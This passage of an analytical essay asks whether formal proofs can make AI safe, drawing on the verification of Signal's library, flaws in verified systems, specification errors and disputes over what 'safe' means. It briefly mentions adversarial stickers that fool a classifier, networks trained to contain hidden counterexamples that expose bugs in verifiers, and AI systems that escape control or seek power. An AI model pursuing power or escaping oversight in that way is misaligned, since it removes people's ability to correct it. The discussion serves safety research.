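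Fetzer's argument shows that (b) isn't a theorem, but not that competent judges seriously dispute it. Doubting (b) just because observation is fallible is general scepticism, which the competent-judges standard sets aside. An engineer who has measured a flow of 4.3 from a pump that should stop at 4 has a serious objection. Without an objection of that kind, Fetzer's argument is not enough to reject (b).

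### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind recently tried to make what it proved match the running system as closely as possible. On 10 November 2026 it announced that AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents working with human experts, had verified the cryptographic library of the messaging app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol.

The protocol's two main parts are PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. PQXDH lets two people agree on a shared secret even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys, so that someone who steals one can read as few earlier or later messages as possible. Cryptographers had already proved a good deal about the design, but programmers often make mistakes when they turn a design into code. DeepMind therefore worked on the compiled library, the instructions that a 64-bit Arm processor executes under Linux, so nobody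 has to trust the compiler that produced them. By contrast, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes AI agents building verified checking tools, lists compilers among the things its readers must still trust, along with proof-checking kernels, a few parsers and the specifications.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that agents first wrote Lean definitions of what each processor instruction does and of how registers, memory and system calls behave. The team and its agents then drafted specifications of the library's cryptography. In outline, about 1.2 million lines of Lean show that the protocol as specified is secure, and another 5.3 million connect the instructions in the binary to the processor definitions to show that the machine code carries out that protocol.

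People influenced the specifications more than any other part of the work. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on DeepMind's Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs, then flagged about 1% of the codebase for a person to recheck. The work took four weeks. DeepMind's paper, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, concludes that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and reports that most of the team's effort went into specifications.

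DeepMind has not disclosed what the work cost, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*. A similar project gives some idea. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that AI agents can verify cryptographic code for a few dollars a line on average, though the cost varies a lot by algorithm and model.

Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the result relies on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that readers have to trust. That is 0.4% of the length of the 6.5-million-line proof. At 100 lines an hour and 40 hours a week, reading the proof would take about 31 years, and reading the 26,000 lines would take six and a half weeks. This is a big improvement, because a few outside experts could read the shorter text, and DeepMind is releasing the specifications as well as the proofs. So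 far, the experts known to have reviewed the specifications worked on the project.

The team also tested whether the method could tell good code from bad. They put two real bugs, which Signal had fixed long before, back into an isolated copy of the code. Both times the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered code was insecure, which is much better evidence than a failure to find a proof of security. The results also show that the specifications were strong enough to exclude those two bugs. They are weaker evidence that the specifications would exclude harms nobody had thought of, since Signal's developers had already recognized both bugs.

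Libnanews reports that the proof includes the basic cryptographic operations only as contracts, meaning that it assumes they do what they should. The proof also does not cover the whole app, every phone or every configuration. Press coverage can obscure these limits. Tom's Hardware first describes the result as "meaning Signal is safe", and later explains that the proof probably wouldn't catch malicious code added to the app to copy messages.

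Said and Morio (2026), in *From Specs to Apps*, found a similar limit before DeepMind's announcement. They attached a monitor to Signal's desktop app and WhatsApp's web app to check that each followed a formal model as it ran. They then deliberately leaked a secret. The monitor detected the leak when the secret was sent in an extra message or a new field of an existing one. It missed the leak when the secret was in the text of a chat message, because users may type anything there.

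### What "secure messaging" includes

A reader who accepts all 26,000 trusted lines must still ask whether they describe the protection users want. Post-compromise security, for example, means that a conversation can become secure again after an attacker steals its keys. Earlier researchers showed that Signal's ratchet provides this within a session, which is one connection between two devices, but Signal allows several sessions in the same conversation. As Said and Morio explain, an attacker who has stolen a user's long-term identity key can start new sessions in parallel, so the property fails for the conversation as a whole. Their tool found the expected attack in its models of both apps. A user who heard only that experts had proved "post-compromise security" might well assume it covered the whole conversation.

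The assumptions about adversaries involve similar choices. PQXDH protects the secrecy of messages against someone who records them now and tries to decrypt them years later with a quantum computer. But the way it authenticates the people communicating still depends on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve. Whether this matters depends partly on when such computers arrive, which experts disagree about.

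Experts sometimes decide that a system is fine even though it fails a specification. Symbolic Software (2026) used an automated tool to check six properties of a model of Signal, and five held. The one that failed was that Bob can be certain Alice's first message came from her. He can't be fully certain until he has replied, because the older handshake in this model lets her write while he is offline. The company calls this an inherent tradeoff, not a vulnerability. That seems reasonable for most people, but a journalist who has to act on an anonymous tip before replying might disagree.

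A second team could help find mistakes in DeepMind's specifications. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a separate public project called Signal Shot, which also aims to verify Signal. Slides by physicist Max Tegmark list attacker models and security properties in the project's first stage. If the two teams write their specifications independently, any differences will be worth examining. Agreement would be good evidence that both had formalised the protocol correctly, but weaker evidence that the protocol meets all of a journalist's needs.

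So DeepMind may well have proved, even by the demanding standard, that this compiled library satisfies these specifications under these assumptions, though outside experts still need time to look for objections. DeepMind's researchers did not make the larger claim that Signal is safe.

### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for failures of this kind in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system runs across several computers, and its developers had published machine-checked proofs about it. The team read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results to users.

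Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system, the network and the disk. For example, one proof assumed that the network would not deliver the same message twice. Real networks sometimes do, and the connecting code did not remove the duplicates. Three more bugs were in specifications, and the other two were in the verification tools. One of those two could cause a tool to report success after the prover had crashed. The team found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves.

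That last finding is impressive, because programmers find protocols of this sort very hard to get right. The proofs worked where they applied, and the failures were in their premises. Most of these failures were also easy to confirm once someone knew where to look. Everyone agrees that a server shouldn't crash when it receives the same message twice, so a single test was enough to show that it had failed.

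### Neural networks and local robustness

Signal's developers can specify what an encryption library should do, but nobody can write a formula for which arrays of pixels show a stop sign, so nobody can prove that an image classifier always recognises one. Researchers usually verify only that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's classification.

Let c(x) be the class that the network assigns to input x, and let x₀ be a particular image. The network is locally robust at x₀, within distance ε, if

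for every x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε implies c(x) = c(x₀).

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The formula therefore requires the network to give the same answer for every image that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel.

Whoever writes the specification chooses ε, sometimes for a good physical reason. If the pump's oxygen monitor is accurate to within 2 percentage points, the engineers can set ε to 2 and prove that an error of that size barely changes the proposed infusion rate. For photographs there is usually no such reason. Researchers who work with small colour images often use 8/255, which is 8 steps on a pixel's 255-step brightness scale, because they want a change too small to alter what a person sees. If ε is too small, the theorem covers almost nothing, but if it is too large, some of the images within that distance will really show something else, and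 a good network should change its answer. People who design test problems also choose ε to make verification neither trivial nor hopeless, which has little to do with safety.

An attacker doesn't have to keep changes within ε either. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign and caused a classifier to label it as a speed limit sign. The stickers changed some pixels by far more than 8/255, so a proof of local robustness would not have covered them.

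A proof of robustness also doesn't show that the original answer was right. A pump controller that proposes a rate of 1 whatever the monitors show is robust for every ε, but it would leave Clinician B's patient, who needs a rate of 3, in pain.

Some networks have more informative specifications. *Reluplex* (2017), a well-known early example by Guy Katz and colleagues, verified properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had replaced a very large lookup table with 45 small neural networks. Each network took inputs such as another aircraft's distance and speed and scored five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One of the properties was that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

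Each network had 300 units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Each unit has two cases, since z is either positive or not. The pump's filter is a tiny network of the same kind, because min(r, 4) = 4 − max(0, 4 − r), and its proof has two lines because it has one such unit. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one at a time. Reluplex split a unit into its two cases only when it could make no progress otherwise. It proved some of the properties and found counterexamples to others.

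These properties covered single pieces of advice, but the system was meant to prevent collisions over a whole flight. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) examined whether it did, in a paper whose title calls the early prototype "unsafe". Even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that followed advice instantly and an intruder that flew in a straight line, they found situations in which the aircraft collided. The earlier properties were therefore not an adequate definition of safety, and in this case everyone could agree why.

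Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. Researchers compare them at VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which teams try to prove or refute properties of a shared set of networks within a time limit. Eight teams entered in 2025, and the tool α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. It computes bounds on each layer's outputs and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose to give an answer. Current tools prove many of the original collision-avoidance properties in seconds. But the networks in the competition are still tiny compared with large language models, so for general-purpose AI even (a) is a serious obstacle.

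Verifiers can also be unsound. VNN-COMP penalises wrong answers far more than it rewards right ones, but the organisers often learn that a "verified" answer is wrong only when another tool finds a counterexample. Xingjian Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain hidden counterexamples and used them to find bugs in leading verifiers.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) describes a subtler gap between the network a verifier analyzes and the one a computer runs. Many verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different chips and software libraries may add them in different orders.

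Jia and Rinard adjusted images until a verifier only just certified them as robust. They then searched within the certified distance and found inputs where rounding changed the network's answer. The verifier's proof could be correct for exact numbers and its conclusion about the running network would still be false. Developers can fix this by including rounding in the model, or by leaving a margin larger than any possible rounding error. A sceptic can test (b) here by running the network on the disputed image.

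### Does every safety proof need an adequacy premise?

According to premise 2 of the central argument, any proof that a system is safe uses an adequacy premise. A short logical argument shows that it must use something of that kind. The theorems about Signal's library contain terms such as "key" and "attacker", and the claims about the processor contain terms such as "register". Suppose none of them contains the word "safe", but somebody concludes from them that the library is safe. If we reinterpret "safe" so that it applies to nothing, and keep all the facts the same, the premises are still true because they don't use the word, but the conclusion is false. So the conclusion doesn't follow from those premises by logic alone, and the proof needs another premise that connects them with safety.

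For some specifications, the connection may hold just because of what "safe" means, the way "bachelor" implies "unmarried". Nobody who understands the word "safe" would then dispute the adequacy premise, but the proof still uses it.

A better objection is that premise 2 demands too much. The adequacy premise covers anything that satisfies φ, while the engineers only care about their own pump. They might say that some pumps that stay below 4 may be unsafe, but theirs also has a good controller and a nurse nearby, so it is safe if it stays below 4. This argument is sensible and avoids the claim about all pumps, but it relies on the controller and the nurse as well as the rate. Once the engineers add those facts to the specification, they need the premise that any pump meeting the longer specification is safe. If they reject that too, because some other pump could meet it and be unsafe, their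 pump must differ from that one in a way they have not mentioned. They could keep adding facts until the description fits only their pump, but then the premise is that a pump exactly like this one is safe, which is what they were trying to prove.

Premise 2 is therefore true if "specification" includes every fact about the system and its surroundings that the argument relies on. It is just as true of gas cylinders and messaging libraries as of AI, and it doesn't make a proof of safety impossible for any of them. Nobody objects to the adequacy premise about the gas cylinder. The question for general-purpose AI is whether competent judges would accept any specification as readily.

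## Specifications that are mistaken and specifications that are disputed

Some objections to a specification identify an error that everyone is glad to learn about. Others arise when everyone understands the specification but people still disagree about whether it captures safety. Premise 3 of the central argument depends on objections that remain after people have fixed the errors.

### Five problems with a specification

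An engineer who wants to limit the pump to 4 units per hour might write r ≤ 4 in a model that measures r in units per minute. The formula then allows 240 units per hour, so it misstates what its author intended.

A specification can also omit cases. "The rate never exceeds 4" describes one pump, so a patient with two pumps could get 8 units an hour while both pumps satisfy the specification. The author allowed this only because they hadn't thought about a second pump.

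Vague words cause a different problem. Suppose the hospital asks that the pump never raise the rate while the patient is drowsy. A patient who keeps nodding off in mid-sentence is drowsy, and one who is doing a crossword isn't, but many patients are in between. A formula has to classify all of them, so the engineers must choose a cut-off, such as fewer than 10 breaths a minute, though 9 or 12 would also be reasonable.

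A specification may rest on a disputed fact. One pharmacologist might think that 4 units an hour can stop a patient with sleep apnoea from breathing, while another thinks it can't. Both want the patient to keep breathing, and a good trial might show which is right.

Finally, a specification may rest on disputed values. Clinicians A and B would still disagree about the limit of 4 even if they agreed on all the facts.

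### Would the parties agree on a correction?

A specification is mistaken if the parties would agree on a correction after seeing every behaviour it permits or forbids and everything known about the effects on people. It is disputed if they still wouldn't agree on one.

By this test, the formula in units a minute and the specification that left out second pumps are both mistaken, because both clinicians would want to correct them as soon as they saw what a patient could receive. The limit of 4 is disputed, because A and B already know its consequences and still disagree about it.

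The vague cut-off for drowsiness could be a mistake in the specification or a sign of a dispute. If the staff would accept anything from 9 to 12 breaths a minute, they can pick a number in that range. But if those who worry about overdose insist on 12 and those who worry about pain insist on 9, they disagree about values, and the vague word obscured this.

The limit is contested for now because the fact about sleep apnoea is disputed. After a trial, the pharmacologists may agree on a lower limit, and they will then say that the old one was mistaken all along. But Premise 3 is about what people can prove at present, so a factual dispute counts until somebody resolves it.

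Seeing the consequences of a definition doesn't always settle a dispute, even when both sides have the same data. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, about 45% of black defendants received a higher-risk score, compared with about 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold the program, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for defendants of either race. Both claims were about right. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, then proved that an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both of these ways when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Many people on each side kept their definition of fairness even though they could see exactly what they would be giving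 up.

A specification can be both mistaken and disputed. If A and B both notice that a limit of 4 is far too high for a small child, they agree that the limit is wrong but may still disagree about what it should be. The sensible procedure is to fix the agreed errors and then apply the test again.

People can also agree to a correction without all believing it is right. A and B might compromise on a minimum rate of 2 for patients in pain just to end a long meeting, and B may still think that a patient who needs 3 is not safe. The test should therefore be whether each party thinks the corrected specification captures safety, not just whether they would sign it.

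Nobody can examine every consequence of a large specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a practical substitute called TiCoder. A programmer asks for something in ordinary language, and a language model writes several candidate programs. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs, and asks the programmer which outputs are right. For example, removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

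The programmer may also answer "undefined", which makes sense if they never had a view about that input. Showing people consequences can therefore give them an intention as well as reveal one they already had. The same could happen to A and B. If they agree about all of a thousand patient records, that is some evidence, but not a guarantee, that they will agree about the next one.

### Turning plain language into formal specifications

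Researchers have made rapid progress on detecting mistaken specifications, mainly because language models now write so many of them. To say what a good translation is, let R_I be the set of input–output pairs that a plain-language request allows, and let R_F be the set that the formal specification allows. The specification is faithful if

R_F = R_I.

If R_F contains a pair that is not in R_I, the specification is too weak, and a verifier may approve a program that gives wrong answers. If R_I contains a pair that is not in R_F, the specification is too strong, and a correct program may fail verification. Researchers often call these failures unsoundness and incompleteness, but they disagree about which is which. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification unsound if it is too weak, while Lahiri calls it incomplete.

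Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a request to find the first position at which a number occurs in a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, the answer is 1. A specification that only requires the list to contain 20 at the chosen position is too weak, because it also accepts 3. One that requires every number in the list to be larger than the one before it is too strong, because it rejects this valid list.

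Nobody has R_I as a complete list, so the team approximated it with test cases. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Its official tests supply valid inputs and correct outputs. Contestants can also "hack" each other by submitting an input meant to break a rival's program. These hacks supply invalid inputs and wrong outputs, chosen by people trying hard to find edge cases. Each problem averages about 230 test cases, and a specification counts as correct only if it classifies all of them correctly. Formal specifications often can't be run like ordinary programs, so the team also extended the Rust verifier Verus to translate them into executable programs.

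Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-source models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. The models often understood problems for which they wrote wrong specifications. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote Python programs that solved 153 of 187 problems for which its specification was wrong and every input had a single correct output. When asked to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

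Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, studied what different scores can detect. They assembled 350 existing Lean tasks and ran GPT-5.6 Sol on them in four setups. Depending on the setup and the set of tasks, between 69% and 96% of attempts produced a specification that Lean accepted as well-formed. Being well-formed is little evidence that a specification means the right thing, since r ≤ 4 is well-formed whatever the units are.

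The team also wrote some specifications with deliberate faults. One was for a program that takes an integer x and returns any larger integer. It correctly required the output to be larger than x, so it got a perfect score on tests of right and wrong outputs. But its condition on inputs was "False", which permits no inputs. Any program satisfies such a specification, because there is no input on which the program could violate it.

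Reference answers can be wrong too. One of the existing tasks asks for the area of a triangle, given a side and the height. The reference specification imposes its requirements only when the side is 0, so for a side of 2 and a height of 3, it allows an area of 999. A model that wrote the correct formula would not match this reference. A low score also did not necessarily mean a bad specification, because 357 of the 469 attempts that did not pass the behavioural tests had errors from the testing software.

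In *AUXSPEC*, the most recent of these projects, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write better specifications. They paired each specification with a second version that a computer could run on test cases, then tried to prove that the two versions agreed on every valid input. They counted a specification as acceptable if it passed the tests and other language models approved it. Their larger model, with 27 billion parameters, wrote an acceptable specification on its first attempt for 65.7% of 300 test problems, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5. Two reviewers examined 100 accepted specifications from the team's models and found errors in 10, all of which were missing conditions on the inputs.

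The team also checked its own 300 test problems and found 14 errors in specifications. In nine cases, somebody had already proved that the two versions agreed, but both were wrong in the same way, and only a person reading the problem noticed. In two other cases, the reader missed the error and the attempt at a proof exposed it. One of these errors involved brackets. The author meant "for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does", but Lean parsed it as "for every i, (if i is below n, then A) holds exactly when B does". The text looks right, but no output can satisfy the specification as Lean parsed it.

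### What better translation can repair

People can check a specification by running it on examples, attacking it with difficult inputs, proving that two versions agree, and having someone read it against the original request. These methods can repair misstatements and many omissions, and they should keep improving. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang and Sun, 2026) adds a check after verification that rejects a program if its specification has lost the substance of the request. Each method finds errors that others miss. Expert reading is valuable but fallible. Lahiri describes a case in which expert reviewers labelled a specification for finding the common elements of two lists "strong", although a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

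All of this assumes there is one R_I. A Codeforces problem has one, because the website decides which answers are correct, but the pump has at least two. Let R_A and R_B be the sets of behaviours that Clinicians A and B count as safe. R_A includes giving a rate of 1 to a patient in pain who needs a rate of 3, and R_B doesn't. So R_F can't equal both, however good the translator is. Lahiri writes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. When a hospital has two users who disagree, somebody has to decide whose request to translate.

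A theoretical argument by Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, has a similar limitation. Young represents the true extent of a concept such as "harm" as a random quantity O, whose entropy H(O) measures how uncertain it is. A specification F carries information about O equal to

H(O) − H(O | F),

where H(O | F) is the uncertainty that remains once we know F. Young concludes that whenever H(O) is above zero, F carries less information than O contains, so every specification of harm is incomplete. But this follows only if H(O | F) is also above zero. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a written record of the toss can carry all of it. Young's further assumption, that harm is external to the system, would have to guarantee that some uncertainty always remains, and this is close to assuming the conclusion.

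Even if the argument works, it describes ambiguity about a single truth. Young suggests estimating the entropy of "harm" by measuring how much people disagree about cases such as medical triage. This would treat A's and B's judgments as noisy measurements of the same quantity, although both A and B are sure of their judgments.

### Is "safe" an essentially contested concept?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that some disputes about words go on forever for good reasons. In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), he discussed art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. People on each side of these disputes have respectable arguments, and no argument settles the matter. He proposed seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

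1. It expresses approval of some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably describe it in different ways, depending on how they rank its parts.
4. People may revise it in unpredictable ways as circumstances change.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and uses the word against them.
6. All sides trace their use back to an original example whose authority they accept.
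7. The continuing competition plausibly helps to preserve or improve what the original example achieved.

"Safe", applied to general-purpose AI, meets the first four conditions fairly easily. Calling a system safe is praise. Safety can involve preventing accidents, resisting misuse, protecting privacy and much else. People rank these differently and add to the list as new systems appear. "Safe" meets the fifth condition at least some of the time, since researchers argue about who is entitled to use the word.

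The last two conditions are more doubtful. There is no general-purpose AI system that everyone agrees was safe, whereas supporters of democracy can argue about which country best continues a tradition they all admire. Few people who worry about biased hiring software trace their idea of safety to aircraft, so commercial aviation is a weak candidate for the original example. It is also too early to say whether the competition is improving anything.

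Gallie added the last two conditions to distinguish a contested concept from a confused one, in which people use the same word for different things and don't really disagree. A and B may be merely confused. In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested testing for this by banning the word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. If A and B can't say "safe", they might agree that the pump prevents overdoses, that it can leave patients in pain, and that the hospital shouldn't use it until someone fixes this. In that case, they were arguing only about a label. But if A wants to connect the pump tomorrow and B doesn't, they have a real disagreement.

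Premise 3 requires only that competent judges disagree now about what "safe" means. Gallie claims that disputes over essentially contested concepts have no end, but premise 3 doesn't need "safe" to be such a concept.

### Rival accounts of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. On this view, work on bias, surveillance and job losses belongs to the field as much as work on terrorism or on AI agents that escape human control. They also argue that researchers should judge each effort by how much harm it would prevent, and that limiting the field to one group of harms is arbitrary.

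They defend this account because many researchers and organisations don't follow it in practice. One common alternative is that AI safety is mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause. The British government moved in this direction in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks rather than on bias or freedom of speech. Another alternative is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which tries to prevent accidents in systems such as aircraft and chemical plants.

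There are good reasons for a narrower account. A catastrophe may be irreversible, and a small field might get more done by concentrating on a few problems. A word that covers every harm may also be of little use for setting priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include environmental harms such as the energy used to train a model. A specification of what the finished model may do can't cover that energy, because developers use it before the model is finished.

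The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson raised a different objection in "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" (2023). They argued that technical research alone can't deal with the dangers of AI, because those dangers depend on the people and institutions that use the systems. They also thought that no group of experts, especially not technologists alone, should decide which harms count. If they are right, a specification could cover every harm on everyone's list and still leave out something important about how the list was made.

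Even definitions that look alike can differ in what they cover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find accounts similar to their own in several places, including definitions from Wikipedia and from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The Center's definition is about "unintended behavior" in machine learning systems, while Wikipedia's also covers misuse. Suppose a criminal asks a model for help with a fraud, and the model helps because its developers trained it to help whoever asks. Whether this is a safety failure depends on the definition.

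Most of these accounts define a research field, whereas the adequacy premise is about systems. A researcher might think that bias belongs to another field and still refuse to call a biased medical system safe. Some of the dispute is also about the label. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that a field's boundaries affect who gets funding, whom the public regards as an expert and who takes part in political discussions. Each side may therefore gain something if its own definition wins, although this doesn't make its reasons any worse.

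Banning the word "safe" would probably remove part of this dispute. Supporters of the narrow account could say "unlikely to cause a catastrophe" and leave other concerns to others. But they would still disagree about what makes a catastrophe unlikely. Some researchers worry mostly about people misusing AI, for example to make biological weapons. Others, influenced by writers such as Nick Bostrom, think highly capable systems may seek resources and power for their own purposes. A specification that forbids only helping with weapons, or only acquiring resources, would do little or nothing to address the other danger. A specification could forbid both, but informed people would still disagree about whether it covered everything that matters.

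### Measured disagreement about what is safe

Researchers have also tried to measure how much people's judgements of safety differ. Lora Aroyo and colleagues (2023) created DICES, a collection of conversations between people and a chatbot in which the people often tried to provoke harmful replies. In one part, about 60 to 70 people in the United States and India rated each of 990 conversations. In the other, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The raters judged whether the chatbot's replies were harmful, biased or misleading, among other things. DICES keeps every rating, along with the rater's age, gender and ethnicity, whereas most safety datasets keep only the majority's answer.

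Some of the differences are certainly noise, because raters get tired, misread replies and press the wrong button. But at least part of the disagreement is systematic. Mistakes of that kind shouldn't depend much on who is rating, yet Christopher Homan and colleagues (2023) analysed ratings of all 1,340 conversations and found that ethnicity and gender together helped predict who would call a conversation unsafe. The effects were especially strong among South Asian and East Asian women.

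DICES shows that different groups of people apply "safe" differently to the same conversations, but this may not be serious disagreement among competent judges. The raters did not hear each other's reasons, and some might have changed their minds if they had. For example, one rater may have recognised an insult that another had never heard, in which case an explanation could have ended the disagreement. DICES therefore doesn't show how much of the difference would remain after a good discussion.

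In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement among AI models. The "specs" are ordinary-language documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave, not formal specifications. The team had language models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6.

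The team counted a request as high-disagreement if the standard deviation of the scores for either value was at least 1.5. Since a standard deviation can't be more than half the range, at least two models must differ by 3 points or more. Over 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement, but the team designed the requests to be difficult, so this count doesn't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. Many of the value pairs also have little to do with safety, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization" in the example about the cloud.

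Zhang and colleagues' results are more informative about ambiguity. The team asked three AI models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published model spec. By majority vote, all five answers failed for 0.7% of the requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed least, and for 9.7% of those on which they disagreed most. When the judges reject all the answers even though they are very different, the spec itself may be at fault, and the team did find principles in it that contradict each other. The 9.7% figure rose to 49.4% when the team counted an answer as failing if any one judge objected, so the result depends heavily on who is judging.

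Any two of the judges agreed about 70% of the time. The team reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about 48% of the time. The judges were reading the same document, and much of their disagreement was about what its words meant. OpenAI could fix a good deal of this with clearer definitions and more examples, so by the test above, those parts of the document are mistaken. They would be disputed only if informed people kept disagreeing about what the clearer version should say, and disagreement among AI models can't establish that.

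### How well supported is premise 3?

Premise 3 is that competent judges seriously dispute the adequacy premise for general-purpose AI. The measurements support premise 3 only modestly, because they mix disputes with noise, ambiguity and ignorance. The published arguments are much better evidence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, Lazar and Nelson, and the people who want to concentrate on catastrophes meet the standard for competent judges, because they know the subject, have considered the other accounts and give reasons that their opponents recognise as relevant.

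People with different definitions of safety could still accept the same specification. The adequacy premise is only that meeting the specification is *enough* for safety. Somebody who cares only about catastrophes could accept a specification that rules out catastrophes as well as bias, fraud and invasions of privacy. So disagreement about which harms count doesn't by itself show that every specification is contested, because a strict enough one might satisfy everybody.

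This is a good reply, but it is hard to carry out. A program that never produces any output would avoid most of the harms on anyone's list, but it would not be a general-purpose AI system. Once a system has to be useful, some of the demands conflict. If it refuses all detailed questions about viruses, it is less likely to help a terrorist, but it also turns away people who are working on vaccines. Some informed people will consider that a harm, and others will consider it a reasonable tradeoff. The COMPAS case shows that two definitions of fairness can conflict in the same way, and writing the specification more carefully will not remove the conflict.

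Nobody has yet written a formal specification that claims to cover everything "safe" means for a general-purpose system, so Premise 3 is partly a prediction about what competent judges would say if they saw one. The prediction is fairly likely to be right, given how much they disagree about the informal versions. It is much less likely to be right for narrow systems and narrow claims. For example, most informed people would probably accept a specification of what it means for a model not to send its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) over a particular network connection, at least once the mistakes in the first draft were fixed.

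Premise 3 could also stop being true. Experiments may settle the disputes about facts, such as how much a chatbot helps someone who wants to make a weapon. For the disputes about values, someone would have to write a specification that a useful system could meet and that people with very different ideas of safety all accepted as sufficient.

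## Proposals for provably safe AI

Several groups of researchers want powerful AI systems to come with proofs of safety, though nobody has yet written a specification of safety that informed people would accept for a general-purpose system. Their proposals differ in what has to be proved and who would write the specification, and some depend much more than others on an agreed meaning of "safe".

### Guaranteed Safe AI

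*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the broadest of these proposals, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI's proposed actions satisfy the specification relative to the world model, and produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee. The AI can remain a black box, because its proposals take effect only if the verifier approves them.

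The pump's filter works in a similar way, but its model includes nothing beyond the motor. To prove that the patient keeps breathing, the engineers would also have to model how the drug affects the patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a guarantee of this kind and meets two further conditions. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and the specification must encode the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The theorem therefore still has the form M ⊨ φ, but M now includes the system's surroundings, and society is supposed to supply φ.

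"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide if built. For world models, Level 0 is having none, Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, Level 3 is a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 is a model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Verifiers range from Level 0, which gives no guarantee, through various kinds of testing to Level 9, a proved upper limit on the probability of failure, and Level 10, a proof short enough for people to read.

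The levels for specifications matter most here:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges go by their own intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal specifications of limited properties |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top level, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | Specifications that an AI assembles from parts that people have audited |
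| 6 | Hand-written formal specifications of comprehensive safety |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in every context |

Clinician A's limit of 4 units an hour is at Level 3, and Clinician B accepts it but doesn't think it is enough. At Level 7, nobody could complain that the specification left something out, but people who want different things would have to agree on what goes in. Going up the levels therefore makes the adequacy premise easier to accept only if people can agree on a longer list of requirements.

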